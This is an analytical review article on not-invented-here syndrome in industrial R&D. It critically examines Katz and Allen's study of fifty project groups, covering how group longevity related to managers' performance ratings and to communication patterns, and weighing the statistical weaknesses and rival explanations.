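# Not-invented-here syndrome and team longevity in industrial research groups

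## What not-invented-here syndrome is and how a group's longevity is measured

Not-invented-here (NIH) syndrome is a research group's belief that it already holds the knowledge worth having in its field, and the accompanying neglect or rejection of outside ideas. Engineers in industrial research and development (R&D) used the phrase before social scientists did, applying it to groups whose membership had hardly changed for years. Katz and Allen (1980) tested this idea in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using data on fifty project groups in one American industrial laboratory. A project group is a small team of engineers or scientists assigned to one technical problem. Katz and Allen linked the syndrome to group longevity, measured as the average time that a group's present members have spent on the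 project, and reported that groups averaging five years or more performed worse than groups in the middle of the range.

### An attitude, a behaviour and a result

Katz and Allen open with what they describe as general folklore among R&D engineers. A group that has kept the same members for several years may begin to think it has a monopoly on knowledge in its specialty. Its members stop considering that outsiders might produce ideas or information useful to them, because they believe their competitors are hopelessly far behind.

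That description covers only what people think. Katz and Allen also claim that a stable group will draw together over time and talk less often with colleagues outside it. They expect its work to get worse once the members have been together for more than a few years.

In *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (December 1980), Katz links a group's attitude to outsiders, its behaviour and its performance in one causal account. Members who have come to see outsiders as competitors, and who reinforce that view in one another, want less contact with them. They follow outside developments less often and give less credit to the ideas that do reach them. As they see less of other groups, their picture of those groups becomes cruder, until all outsiders merge into "one large inept entity". This isolation strengthens the attitude that caused it, and work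 that depends on outside information suffers.

The story is plausible, but each step in it needs its own evidence. Contact with outsiders can fall without any contempt for them. Much of Katz's account of stable groups concerns comfort and habit, with people settling into routines and preferring to talk with those who already agree with them. An engineer can lose touch this way while still thinking highly of the people he no longer calls. A group can also meet its rivals at every conference and still hold them in contempt. Its low opinion may even be correct, which Katz allows for when he writes that the attitude reduces contact whether or not the facts warrant it.

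Less outside contact does not always damage a group's work. Katz grants in a footnote that a group with fairly routine tasks and a stable technology may manage with its own expertise, at least while that technology stays important. He expects isolation to do harm where the technology changes fast and the task calls for invention. Poor work may also have other causes, such as who the group's members are or how dull the assignment has become.

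In the two 1980 papers, engineers logged whom they spoke to, and managers rated the projects' performance. Neither paper reports a measure of what the engineers thought of outsiders, so the attitude that gives the syndrome its name is only an explanation of the other findings. A separate line of research studies that attitude directly.

### Group longevity

Katz measured group longevity by averaging the members' own estimates, in years and months, of how long they had been with their current project group. Katz and Allen call the same quantity mean project tenure. The groups had between 3 and 15 professionals from the laboratory, so missing figures for a couple of long-serving members could shift the average a good deal. Katz kept a group in the analysis only if he had figures for more than three quarters of its members.

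Suppose a group of ten has four members who have been on the project for five years and six who joined a year ago. Their tenures add up to 4 × 5 + 6 × 1 = 26 years, and dividing by ten gives a group longevity of 2.6 years. Just before the six joined, the four veterans had a longevity of 4 years, and the new arrivals cut it to 1.6. An old team that hires fast therefore has low longevity. If nobody joins or leaves, longevity rises by one year every year, so this group will pass the five-year line in about two years and five months.

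Group longevity reflects how long members have been on the team, and is easy to confuse with the age of the project. Katz describes an electronics company that had been working on a flat television picture tube for over 25 years, with a team whose members averaged 2.3 years on the job. Most of the fifty groups he studied were probably on long-running projects too, in areas such as fibre forming, urethane and yarn technology, so a low longevity score usually meant that people had come and gone, and was a poor guide to when the work began.

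Group longevity also differs from members' age and time with the company. A 58-year-old chemist who joined the project last month adds one month to the total, however long her career. The measures tend to rise together, because people age while they work on a project. Any claim about the effects of longevity therefore has to address the possibility that age explains them.

Katz describes longevity as the average time that members have worked together, which is a little loose. If the four veterans in the group of ten started at the same time, each of the six pairs of veterans has worked together for five years. The other 39 pairs include at least one newcomer and have worked together for one year. The average pair has therefore shared about a year and a half, well below the mean tenure of 2.6 years. The two figures are equal when everyone arrived together and differ when the group mixes veterans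 and newcomers.

Mean tenure also leaves out how much members' tenures differ, which researchers call tenure dispersion. Ten people who all joined 2.6 years ago have the same group longevity as four veterans and six newcomers whose tenures average 2.6 years, though the two groups would probably run meetings differently. The usual measure of dispersion is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. It is about two years in the mixed group and zero in the uniform one.

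Katz points out that much of a group's longevity depends on staffing policy, since a laboratory can replace nearly everybody every several years or change people one at a time and more often. If a group of ten replaces its longest-serving member every year, after a decade its members' tenures run from zero to nine years. Its longevity, the average of those tenures, then moves between 4.5 and 5.5 years while the policy lasts. In a group that keeps everyone for ten years and then starts afresh, longevity rises from zero to ten years before returning to zero. Averaged over a decade, longevity is about five years under both policies, although working life in the two groups is quite different.

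### Reading the evidence: correlation, the inverted U and the snapshot

Most findings about longevity are correlations. A correlation, *r*, is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At +1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line, and at 0 a straight line does not help predict one quantity from the other. Among the fifty groups, Katz found a correlation of 0.47 between longevity and the average age of the members. Squaring it gives 0.22, which means that differences in average age are associated with about a fifth of the variation in longevity. Groups with older members tended to have greater longevity, but a group of young members could still be long-standing and a middle-aged group could be recently formed.

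Small samples can produce correlations by chance. With fifty groups, researchers usually call *r* statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.28 in either direction, because chance alone would produce a value that large less than one time in twenty. A correlation also does not show what causes what. Longevity might lower performance, poor performance might affect who stays, or something else might affect both.

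Katz and Allen expected a new group's performance to rise while its members learn the subject and each other's strengths, and to fall later as they lose touch with the world outside. Plotted against longevity, performance would then form a hump, or inverted U. An ordinary correlation can miss this pattern entirely. If five groups with average tenures of one, two, three, four and five years score 4, 5, 6, 5 and 4, the correlation is exactly zero, although tenure predicts every score. To detect a hump, researchers can fit a curve that includes the square of tenure and check whether the squared term improves the fit by more than chance would. They can also look at one side of the hump at a time, as Katz and Allen did when they calculated correlations only for the 30 groups with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years.

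A harder problem is that the fifty-group study is cross-sectional, so it compares different groups over a single period and does not follow the same groups as they age. Suppose a laboratory has five strong groups and five weak ones, and no group ever gets better or worse. Every three years the managers break up the strong groups and use their people to start new ones, which are also strong. The weak groups stay together because nobody wants their people. A researcher who visits after ten years will find that all the long-serving groups are weak and all the recent ones are strong. Longevity will seem very strongly related to poor performance, even though no group has declined.

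Only a longitudinal study, which returns to the same groups year after year, can distinguish that laboratory from one in which groups really do decline over time. In his closing pages, Katz writes that with cross-sectional data one cannot be sure what happens to a project group as its members interact over a long period, and that about decline one can strictly speaking "only speculate". Yet both 1980 papers freely use the words "decay" and "deterioration", which are best read as shorthand for a difference between groups of short and long standing.

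### Three earlier studies and their peaks

By Katz and Allen's account, three studies before 1980 found that a group's performance rose and then fell as its average tenure increased. In H. A. Shepard's 1956 study of creativity in R&D teams, which covered only a small number of groups, performance improved up to an average tenure of about 16 months and then dropped. Katz and Allen place the best tenure in D. Pelz and F. Andrews's *Scientists in Organizations* (1966) at about four or five years, while Katz, writing eight months later, places it slightly below four. In 1970 C. G. Smith reported that performance in 49 R&D groups at an oil firm peaked at an average tenure of three to four years.

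The studies agree that performance rises and then falls as a group ages, but the peak Shepard found and the one Pelz and Andrews found differ by a factor of about three. This may be partly because they studied different kinds of groups. Katz and Allen note in a footnote that they can't tell from the earlier work whether its "groups" were project teams or departments built around a discipline, and they presume a mixture. The distinction matters because specialists in a department work on a variety of problems and keep up with their specialty, while members of a project team focus on one product and lose touch with their original field. On that reasoning, a project team should peak sooner than a department, and a study that mixes the two should find a peak somewhere in between.

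Pelz and Andrews's evidence has had the closest outside scrutiny. Cohen (1991), in *Size, Age and Productivity of Scientific and Technical Research Groups*, re-examined the data behind a range of claims about the best size and age for a research group. The relevant chapter of Pelz and Andrews's book, by Wells and Pelz, covers 49 industrial and 34 government groups. (Katz also gives a count of 49 for Smith's oil firm. This may be a coincidence or an error in one of the accounts.) Wells and Pelz used organisation charts to identify groups of scientists or engineers who reported to the same chief, but Cohen observes that people with the same chief may not work on the same task.

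To measure performance, Wells and Pelz used colleagues' scores of each scientist's scientific contribution and overall usefulness. They converted the scores to percentiles, averaged them over each group, and added or subtracted constants so that the results no longer varied with things like the members' ages or the proportion with doctorates. The scores for scientific contribution drifted downward as average tenure rose, and Cohen describes no peak in them. The scores for usefulness zigzagged, with a downward trend too weak to rule out chance. Wells and Pelz located their peak in this zigzag but did not test it statistically. Cohen concludes that the peak may reflect "hot pursuit of a statistical fluctuation in a variable of uncertain meaning".

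The objection about the missing test is hard to answer, because any jagged line has a highest point, and without a test we can't tell whether a second sample would peak in the same place. The differences were not large either. Lecture slides from a management course on MIT OpenCourseWare plot the performance of Pelz and Andrews's groups against mean tenures of up to twelve years, on a scale that runs only from the 40th to the 55th percentile.

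Cohen's objection to the ratings themselves is less persuasive for industrial research. He prefers publication counts and complains that the ratings hardly matched the scientists' output of reports and papers. But he also notes that companies do research to gain profitable knowledge and patents, and that papers are at most a by-product. In a company laboratory, the opinions of informed colleagues may be the best record of whether a group's work was useful.

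Cohen concludes from his survey that there is no reliable evidence for a best age, or range of ages, for a research group. However, the studies that most influenced that conclusion measured something other than longevity. Stankiewicz examined 172 Swedish academic groups in natural science and technology and found that size and age together accounted for 4% of the variation in output per scientist, but he counted age from the year the group formed. By that measure, the flat-tube team was over 25 years old. Wispé's study of 28 American psychology departments is more relevant because he also looked at how many people joined and left each department. He found no connection between turnover and productivity in the 1960s. But academic psychologists in the same department are a poor stand-in for a team developing a fibre, so the result is only weak evidence against the industrial findings.

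Cohen adds that he knows of no study comparing how different measures of a group's age relate to its output. Katz and Allen had made a similar comparison in 1980, using managers' ratings instead of publications. They compared project tenure with the members' ages and their years with the laboratory.

Katz and Allen sorted their groups into five bands of average tenure and started the top band at five years, partly because the three earlier studies had found low performance at such tenures. Their other reason was that five years was a common estimate for the half-life of technical information, the time in which half of what an engineer knows goes out of date. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their own summary, in which Pelz and Andrews's groups performed best at four or five years. A group with an average tenure of exactly five years would be close to its peak according to the summary,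 but already in the low-performance band. Katz's later figure of slightly under four years reduces the conflict, though he does not explain the change.

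## Fifty project groups in one American laboratory: performance and time together

### The laboratory and its managers' ratings

The fifty groups worked at a large American corporation's research facility, which was located away from its other sites. When Katz and Allen gathered their data in the mid-1970s, the facility had about 735 staff, including 345 engineers and scientists. These professionals worked in seven departments and 61 project groups. Nobody belonged to more than one group, and the groupings stayed the same during the study. Katz and Allen obtained complete data for 50 groups (82%) and do not describe the other eleven. If long-serving groups were more likely to leave questionnaires blank, the sample lacks some of the teams most relevant to the study.

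Twelve groups did research, 21 developed new products or processes, and 17 did technical service, which means improving the company's existing products and processes. The laboratory's management could not devise an objective measure for comparing such different work. Katz and Allen therefore interviewed the seven department managers and two laboratory directors individually and asked them to rate the overall technical performance of every project they knew well enough to judge, on a scale from one (very low) to seven (very high). The managers considered schedule, budget and cost, innovativeness, adaptability, and cooperation with other parts of the company, and could add their own criteria. On average, 4.7 managers rated each group, and the group's score is the mean of their ratings.

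The managers did not know what the study was for. Katz notes in a footnote to his December 1980 paper that when he talked to them afterwards, none could easily pick out the projects with high group longevity. In *Project Performance and the Influence of Group Longevity*, an essay for managers, Katz (1982) reports that they were often surprised to learn that any of their teams averaged five years or more. This strengthens the design, because a manager who believed that teams get worse with age could hardly have marked the old ones down for it without knowing which they were.

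The ratings had a Spearman-Brown reliability of 0.81. This number estimates how closely the averaged scores would correlate with the scores of a second, similar panel. The formula is

R = k*r* / (1 + (k − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the typical correlation between two raters and k is the number of raters. R rises as a panel grows, even if its members agree no better than before. With k = 4.7 and R = 0.81, *r* comes to about 0.48, and if Katz and Allen used all nine judges as k, it comes to only 0.32. Two managers picked at random therefore agreed moderately about which projects were going well. Katz's later description of the consensus as "extremely high" is generous, though an average over several managers is still a usable score.

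One of the criteria was cooperation with other parts of the company, and managers who took it into account would have given higher marks to groups that talked to marketing and manufacturing. Katz and Allen then used those conversations to help explain the marks, so their explanation may be partly circular.

### Five bands of ten groups

The groups' scores ran from 3.0 to 6.4, with an average of 4.59 and a standard deviation of 0.76. Group longevity ran from several months to almost 13 years. Its average was 3.41 years, but half the groups were below about 2.6 years, so a small number of very stable teams pulled the average up. Katz (1980), in *Project Performance and Group Longevity*, a conference paper on the same data, gives these figures for the five bands:

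| Average time on the project | Number of groups | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 10 | 4.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 10 | 4.89 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 10 | 4.87 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 10 | 4.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 years or more | 10 | 4.07 | 0.52 |

Katz and Allen tested these differences with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the spread between the band averages with the spread of groups within each band. The ratio (F) was 2.89. If longevity and ratings were unrelated, a ratio at least that large would occur about one time in thirty. The test covers all five bands together, so it does not show which bands differ from each other.

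Performance in the table looks more like a plateau than the peak at two to four years that Katz and Allen had predicted. The three middle bands are within 0.07 of one another, a negligible difference on a seven-point scale with this much scatter, and a group averaging four and a half years did as well as one averaging two. The longest-serving groups scored 0.79 below the average of the middle thirty, slightly more than one standard deviation for the whole sample. The newest groups scored 0.57 below it, and their ratings varied far more than those of any other band, with some teams doing very well and others badly.

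Performance ratings varied least among the longest-serving groups. Katz reports that the managers rated all ten of them average or below average. This is arguably more striking than the difference in means, because a few very poor teams could lower a mean even if others did well. With no successful long-serving team to study, Katz could not find out what such a team does differently.

Katz chose the bands partly by looking at the data. He plotted the ratings, saw three periods (before 1.5 years, 1.5 to 5 years, and after 5 years), and divided the middle period into three equal parts. Placing cutoffs where the plot seems to bend tends to exaggerate the differences between bands, and the same cutoffs would probably give a weaker result in a second laboratory. This is less of a problem for the five-year cutoff, because Katz also had reasons for it that did not come from the plot.

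The decline appeared in all three kinds of work. Among the 30 groups with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years, the correlation between longevity and rating was −0.62 for research (6 groups), −0.39 for development (12 groups) and −0.44 for technical service (12 groups). Among the 20 newer groups, ratings rose with longevity, and Katz's conference paper gives correlations of 0.19 for research (6 groups), 0.57 for development (9 groups) and 0.64 for technical service (5 groups). Each correlation comes from too few groups to mean much on its own, but all six have the expected sign.

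### The fitted curve

To describe the whole relationship in one formula, Katz and Allen fitted a curve to a smoothed version of their data:

Y = 4.89 × X^0.27 × e^(−0.10X)

Here Y is the performance rating, X is the group's average tenure in years, and e is the constant 2.718 (approximately). The formula multiplies a term that rises with tenure by one that falls. Katz and Allen interpret the rising term, X^0.27, as team-building, the learning they expected in a new group. They interpret the falling term, e^(−0.10X), as a decay that may come from not-invented-here syndrome, though they write that its causes are still undetermined.

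The team-building term multiplies the rating by 2^0.27, or about 1.21, each time tenure doubles, while the decay term lowers it by about 10% each year. A group that goes from one year to two gains 21% from team-building and loses 10% to decay, so its rating rises. Going from two years to four, it gains another 21% but loses 18%. Going from four to eight, it gains 21% again but loses 33%.

The peak comes where the two rates are equal. Team-building adds at a proportional rate of 0.27/X per year and decay subtracts at a constant rate of 0.10 per year, so the curve turns at X = 0.27/0.10 = 2.7 years. The formula then gives these ratings:

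| Average tenure | Rating from the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.4 |
| 2 years | 4.8 |
| 2.7 years | 4.9 |
| 4 years | 4.8 |
| 5 years | 4.6 |
| 10 years | 3.4 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Between two and four years, performance changes by about a tenth of a point, much less than two managers would typically disagree by, so reaching 2.7 years is no reason to break up a team. The formula gives only the point where one particular smooth curve peaks. Katz and Allen give a range of two to four years.

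Katz and Allen read more into the two terms than the data can support. They call the gap between the two component curves an area for management to work on, and suggest that once people understand the decay, policies could bring actual performance closer to the team-building curve. If a laboratory removed the decay entirely, the rating would be 4.89 × X^0.27, which is 5.9 at two years, 7.5 at five and 9.1 at ten, on a scale that runs from one to seven. The formula also gives a brand new group a rating of zero, which is below the scale's minimum.

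The labels are also an interpretation. Katz and Allen did not measure team-building or decay separately. They chose a formula whose shape resembled the plot, and any hump can be written as a rising curve multiplied by a falling one. The same curve would fit equally well if performance rose early because managers closed down weak new projects and fell later because fresh assignments were scarce.

### Why the fit looks so strong

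Katz and Allen report that the curve correlates at 0.91 with the smoothed data and accounts for over 80% of its variance. Longevity accounts for much less of the differences between the groups themselves.

They smoothed the ratings with a moving average, ordering the groups by longevity and averaging the ratings of neighbouring groups, apparently ten at a time. With fifty groups this produces 41 points, the first an average of groups 1 to 10 and the next of groups 2 to 11. Averaging cancels most of the variation peculiar to each group. Ratings within a band typically differed from the band's average by about 0.7, while an average of ten such ratings typically differs from its true value by only about 0.2. Neighbouring points also share nine of their ten groups, so they lie close together. Even random ratings would form a gently winding line after this treatment, and a formula with three adjustable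 numbers can often follow such a line closely.

The 0.91 therefore measures how well the curve fits the averages after smoothing has removed most of the scatter, not how well longevity predicts an individual group's rating. Smoothing also narrows the range of tenure in the fitted data. Each point averages ten groups, so the last point represents the ten longest-serving groups, whose average tenure must have been around seven years to give the sample its overall mean. The curve agrees well with their rating there (4.1 against 4.07), but its figure of 3.4 at ten years lies beyond the data Katz and Allen fitted.

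Katz took a more careful approach in December 1980. He smoothed the data again, using a method by the statistician John Tukey, but says he did so only to picture the data, not to test a hypothesis. For the test he used the original ratings. A straight line through them gave a correlation of 0.16, and adding the square of tenure, which allows a hump, raised the multiple correlation (the correlation between the actual ratings and those the equation predicts) to 0.29. Squaring 0.29 gives 0.084, so the fitted curve accounts for about 8% of the variation in ratings, a tenth of what the smoothed figure suggests. The same equation fitted to fifty random ratings would on average account for about 4%.

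Katz calls the improvement in correlation from 0.16 to 0.29 significant. Calculated from his rounded correlations, the F value for adding the squared term is about 3.0, below the roughly 4.05 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. It is significant at the 10% level, which Katz also marks in his tables. On this test, the evidence for a hump in the raw data is only suggestive.

Some of that weakness comes from Katz's choice of a parabola, which has to fall ever more steeply on both sides of its peak. The ratings instead stay level for several years and then settle at a lower level. The five bands can follow such a pattern, and they account for about 20% of the variation. This somewhat overstates their explanatory power, since five bands drawn at random would account for about 8%. Imprecise ratings explain much less of the weakness, because correcting for their reliability of 0.81 would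 raise the multiple correlation only from 0.29 to about 0.32. Longevity is therefore associated with a small to moderate part of the differences in performance at this laboratory, and other factors account for most of them.

### The published versions

Both working papers became journal articles in 1982. Katz and Allen's was published as "Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome" in the January issue of *R&D Management*, and Katz's as "The Effects of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Performance" in the March issue of *Administrative Science Quarterly*. The articles draw on the same fifty groups, so neither can count as a replication of the other, although people usually cite them as separate studies.

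The versions differ on when the decline begins. In their April 1980 paper, Katz and Allen placed it after four years of average tenure, based on the smoothed data. In his December paper, Katz placed it at five years or more. The abstract of the *R&D Management* article describes performance as rising up to 1.5 years, holding steady for a time, and declining noticeably by five years, which matches the band averages better than the April paper's peak does. By December, Katz had also withdrawn the April papers' claim that performance was best at a particular level of tenure dispersion, having found no clear relationship.

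Katz also changed the wording of the conclusions. In the abstract of the December working paper, Katz wrote that reduced communication harmed the "technical performance and innovativeness" of project groups. The *Administrative Science Quarterly* abstract mentions only technical performance, which is more accurate because the managers gave one overall rating and innovativeness was only one of the things they considered. That abstract is bolder, though, in stating that groups "became increasingly isolated" as their membership grew more stable, a change over time that nobody observed.

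Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare cite the *R&D Management* article and plot smoothed performance against team tenure, but the plot's label gives 45 chemical industry projects instead of 50. The plot doesn't show how widely the individual groups were scattered around the smoothed curve.

### Rival explanations

The ten longest-serving groups may have done worse for reasons unrelated to their time together. Katz and Allen examined several of these, some much more thoroughly than others.

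Groups with long tenure also had older members, so their weaker performance might have come from engineers losing their edge with age. Among the 30 groups with at least 2.5 years of average tenure, performance correlated at −0.39 with longevity and at −0.28 with average age. Katz and Allen separated the two effects using partial correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities are related after removing the part of each that varies with a third. With longevity held constant, the correlation between age and performance almost vanished, to −0.08. With age held constant, the correlation between longevity and performance weakened to −0.28.

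This evidence favours longevity, but it is weaker than Katz and Allen's confident summary suggests. They mark the −0.28 as significant only at the 10% level, using a one-sided test, in which only a decline counts as a finding. A two-sided test at the same level would require about −0.31. Age did poorly in the comparison, and longevity did not do much better.

Among the same 30 groups, company tenure had a correlation of −0.23 with performance, but this changed to +0.20 with project longevity held constant. Although the second correlation is not significant, it gives no support to the idea that long service in one company makes people less effective regardless of their project. Katz and Allen suggest that company veterans may even help a project, provided they don't stay on the same one for too long.

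Katz's December paper repeats both comparisons on all fifty groups and allows performance to rise and then fall with each variable. Age and company tenure together had a multiple correlation of 0.24 with performance, accounting for about 6% of the variation. Adding longevity raised the correlation to 0.39, or about 15% of the variation. Adding age to the other two variables raised it from 0.32 to 0.39, and adding company tenure to the other two raised it from 0.36 to 0.39. Katz found only the improvement from longevity significant. On the rounded figures, even that improvement is close to the 10% significance threshold and misses the 5% threshold. The effects of three overlapping measures of time are hard to separate with only fifty groups, and these tests do about as much as the sample allows.

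Long-serving groups might perform worse because a laboratory leaves people in them whom no other group wants. Katz checked for this and found that the ten long-serving groups did not differ significantly from the thirty of intermediate tenure in their members' education, the number of technical reports they wrote, or the number of professional journals they said they read. Their supervisors had not been in place longer either. These are rough indicators, since an engineer can write many reports of little value and a supervisor's time on a project is weak evidence of the staff's ability.

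About five years after collecting the data, Katz checked which engineers had been promoted. Of those from the middle groups, 15% had become laboratory supervisors or managers, compared with 13% of those from the long-serving groups. The company had meanwhile introduced a second promotion ladder for technical experts who do not manage people. On that ladder, 12% from the middle groups had risen above project leader, compared with 19% from the long-serving groups. Katz concludes that neither individual competence nor the importance of the engineers' work can explain the gap in performance.

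His conclusion is reasonable, because the same management that rated these groups poorly promoted their members at similar rates, which suggests it did not think them poor engineers. But the numbers are small. At the facility's average of between five and six professionals per group, ten groups contain about 57 people, so 13% is seven or eight promotions and 19% is eleven. Two or three decisions either way would change the comparison. Promotion also rewards experience and length of service, and the long-serving groups had older members, so they might have been due more promotions than they got. The figures also leave out engineers who had left the company, so they would not show whether a declining group had lost its best people to competitors.

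A group with a dull project might stay together because nobody thinks the project worth disturbing, and managers may rate the group as average because there is little left to achieve. Katz asked members how fast the techniques, skills and information needed for their projects were changing, and how much they depended on other parts of the organisation. The answers did not differ significantly between the five bands of longevity, either overall or within each type of work. So the long-serving groups did not see their projects as unusually slow-moving or isolated. But this evidence comes only from the members, and people who have lost touch with their field may misjudge how fast it is changing.

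The more serious gap is that Katz, as he acknowledges, could not control for whether a project was in early design, laboratory testing or the handover to production. A team that solved the interesting problems in its third year and spent its seventh on small refinements would look less innovative to a manager without having lost any of its ability. Katz treats the equal promotion rates as evidence that the projects were no less visible or important to the company, but this evidence is only indirect, since a company can promote people whose project has become less important.

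Staffing alone could produce the pattern if managers split up strong groups and left weak ones together. The promotion figures count slightly against this explanation, because members of long-serving groups were promoted about as often as others. But managers are more likely to break up a good team through sideways transfers, which Katz and Allen did not track, so the explanation is essentially untested. It would also account for the result that seems to count most against long-serving groups, that none of the ten old groups was among the top performers.

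The study looked once at fifty groups in a single company, which had its own habits of hiring and moving people, so it can't show whether another company would have the same pattern. Katz and Allen acknowledge this in their discussion, and list promotion policies, economic conditions and organisational structure among the things that might change the result. They wonder in particular about matrix organisations, in which engineers belong to both a project and a specialist department, and so keep a link to their field however long the project lasts. By the time he wrote his 1982 essay, Katz had early results from other companies, where a large number of the groups with more than five years together were performing well.

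## The same fifty groups: who stopped talking to whom, and why

Managers rated the longest-serving groups lower, and Katz and Allen looked for the reason in the engineers' conversations. Katz argues that engineers depend on talk more than scientists do. Scientists publish their results in papers that colleagues elsewhere can read, while engineers usually produce a physical thing, whose documentation is often hard to understand without someone to explain it. A project group therefore learns about developments elsewhere mostly by talking to people, and a group that talks to fewer people should learn less.

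### Fifteen days of conversation

On one randomly chosen day in each of 15 weeks, the laboratory's professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work that day, and how many times. The researchers sampled each weekday equally often and told people to leave out social chat and anything in writing. The response rate was 93%. When someone missed a week, the researchers scaled up that person's other figures to compensate.

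When two people inside the laboratory talked, both should have listed the conversation, and in 68% of cases both did. Katz and Tushman (1979) point out in an earlier paper on the same laboratory, *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics*, that conversations with outsiders had no second form to check against. This is awkward because not-invented-here syndrome is about contact with outsiders, and an engineer who thinks little of them might also be more likely to forget a phone call from one.

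The researchers sorted the conversations into six channels:

| Channel | The other person | Did talk differ with group longevity? |
|---|---|---|
| Intraproject | A member of the same project group | Yes |
| Departmental | Another professional in the same department | No |
| Laboratory | A professional in another department of the laboratory | No |
| Organizational | Someone in another division, such as marketing or manufacturing | Yes |
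| External professional | Someone at a university, consulting firm or professional society | Yes |
| Operational | A vendor or supplier | No |

The score for organizational and external talk is the number of conversations per person. Intraproject talk needed a different adjustment because people in large groups have more colleagues to talk to. A group of three has six possible links (counting each direction separately) and a group of fifteen has 210. Katz and Tushman adjusted for the logarithm of the number of possible links. The resulting score has no natural unit, so Katz rescaled it to average 100 across the fifty groups.

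### Three quieter channels

Katz's April paper gives the scores for the three channels that differed:

| Average time on the project | Intraproject (average = 100) | Organizational (per person per month) | External professional (per person per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 42 | 17.5 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 101 | 20.3 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 110 | 30.0 | 2.04 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 180 | 25.6 | 1.83 |
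| 5 years or more | 69 | 20.4 | 0.69 |

Members of the ten longest-serving groups talked among themselves about half as much as members of the thirty groups in the middle bands. They also had 57% fewer conversations with outside professionals and 19% fewer with other divisions. The newest groups also communicated little, and talked among themselves even less than the longest-serving groups.

The percentage difference in contact with outside professionals is large, but the number of conversations is small. Engineers in the middle bands talked to an outside professional about once every three weeks and those in the long-serving groups about once every six, a difference of roughly one conversation per person per month. One call at the right moment may save a project a year of work, but the engineers did not record what they learned from these conversations.

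Only the intraproject differences are significant at the 5% level. The other two reach the 10% level. With six channels tested, chance alone would produce at least one difference of that size nearly half the time, but it would produce at least three less than 2% of the time, assuming that the channels vary independently. So the overall pattern is probably real, though either of the weaker results could be a fluke.

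The result for organizational talk is the least certain. Among the 30 groups with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years, Katz and Allen found that external professional talk fell as longevity rose (a correlation of −0.32), and intraproject talk fell significantly too. Organizational talk showed no strong decline, although their discussion lists it among the things that were lower in long-serving groups.

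Katz describes the pattern of outside contact as congruent with the pattern of performance, but the two match only in part. Groups with a mean tenure of 1.5 to 2.4 years had the highest mean rating (4.89), yet they talked to other divisions about as much as the long-serving groups, whose mean rating was 4.07. Ratings stayed level across the middle three bands while intraproject talk nearly doubled, so the extra talk does not seem to have improved performance.

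The fall in intraproject talk surprised Katz and Allen, who had predicted the opposite. They reasoned that as a stable group lost touch with outsiders, its members would turn to each other for advice, grow closer and talk more, up to some saturation point. They leave open whether the members of these quiet groups felt more or less close to one another. Departmental talk also did not follow the pattern they expected, which was to be highest in new groups and fall off afterwards.

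In April, Katz also wrote that he had expected more talk inside long-serving groups, and offered a possible explanation for finding less. In the December paper, the same explanation appears in the introduction, where Katz calls reduced intraproject talk "likely" before he presents any data. Someone who read only that paper would think he had predicted the result, when he had expected the opposite. The data are the same either way, but they don't support an explanation devised to fit them.

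### The group's time together matters more than the engineer's

Long-standing groups consist mostly of engineers who have been on the project for a long time, so these groups might talk less simply because long-serving engineers do. Katz tested this by comparing engineers with less than five years on their project to those with five or more, within groups of short, medium and long standing. In groups of similar longevity, the two sets of engineers did not differ significantly in how much they talked, but engineers with similar tenure talked different amounts depending on their group's longevity. He reports very similar results with other cutoffs, and he found no clear trend when he plotted how much engineers talked against their own tenure, ignoring their groups.

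On this evidence, an engineer who had joined a long-serving group the year before was about as quiet as the veterans around him, and one with seven years on a project was about as talkative as the recent arrivals who made up most of his group. Katz concludes that people take their communication habits from the group.

Some of the similarity between colleagues' scores for intraproject talk comes from the measure itself. A conversation between a veteran and a newcomer counts for both of them, so a newcomer whose colleagues rarely talk to him must have a low score. External talk has no such constraint, because one member can phone a university every day while the rest phone nobody. The similarity of colleagues' scores for external talk is therefore better evidence for Katz's conclusion.

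Members of a group also share a project, a supervisor and usually a corridor. Any of these could make them all talk less, whether or not they influenced one another. The comparison covers a few hundred engineers but only ten long-serving groups, and people in the same group do not provide independent evidence about the effect of the group. The test does make it less likely that individual engineers simply withdraw as they get older or spend longer on one problem.

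### Research, development and technical service

A drop in communication harms a group only if the group needed that communication, and Katz and Tushman had already found that the need depends on the type of work. They reasoned that a research problem means much the same thing everywhere, so a university chemist can help without knowing the company. Development problems depend on the company's own machinery, terminology and priorities, so an outside expert would need a long briefing before giving useful advice. As Katz puts it in his 1982 essay, an engineer with an excellent degree still has to learn how to be an effective engineer at Du Pont or General Electric.

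Katz and Tushman used the same 15 weeks of logs. They classified 55 of the laboratory's projects by type, using the members' own descriptions of the work, and separated problem-solving conversations from administrative ones. When they put all the projects together, the groups that talked more did not get higher ratings, on any internal channel. The connections appeared only within types:

- Research groups had higher ratings if their members talked more about technical problems with each other and with outside professionals.
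- Development groups had higher ratings if they talked more with marketing and manufacturing, while talk with outside professionals made no clear difference. Katz and Tushman suggest that these groups do better when a few members handle the outside contacts for everyone, a role later sections discuss under the name of gatekeeper.
- Technical service groups had higher ratings if they talked more with outside professionals, which Katz and Tushman had not expected. More administrative talk within the group went with lower ratings, and more problem-solving talk within it made no clear difference.

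These findings are weaker than they look, especially for research projects. Katz and Tushman's final equation for the 13 research projects uses four measures of talk and has a multiple correlation of 0.95 with the ratings. But they picked those four from about fourteen candidates, and when there are more candidates than projects, some combination will nearly always fit well.

Katz then looked at the 30 groups with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years to see which kind of communication fell most with longevity in each type of group. In the six research groups it was external professional talk, which had a correlation of −0.51 with longevity, though this is not significant for so few groups. In the 12 development groups it was organizational talk (−0.53), and in the 12 technical service groups it was intraproject talk (−0.72). Katz concludes in the 1982 essay that each type of group lost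 the most contact in the area that mattered most to its performance.

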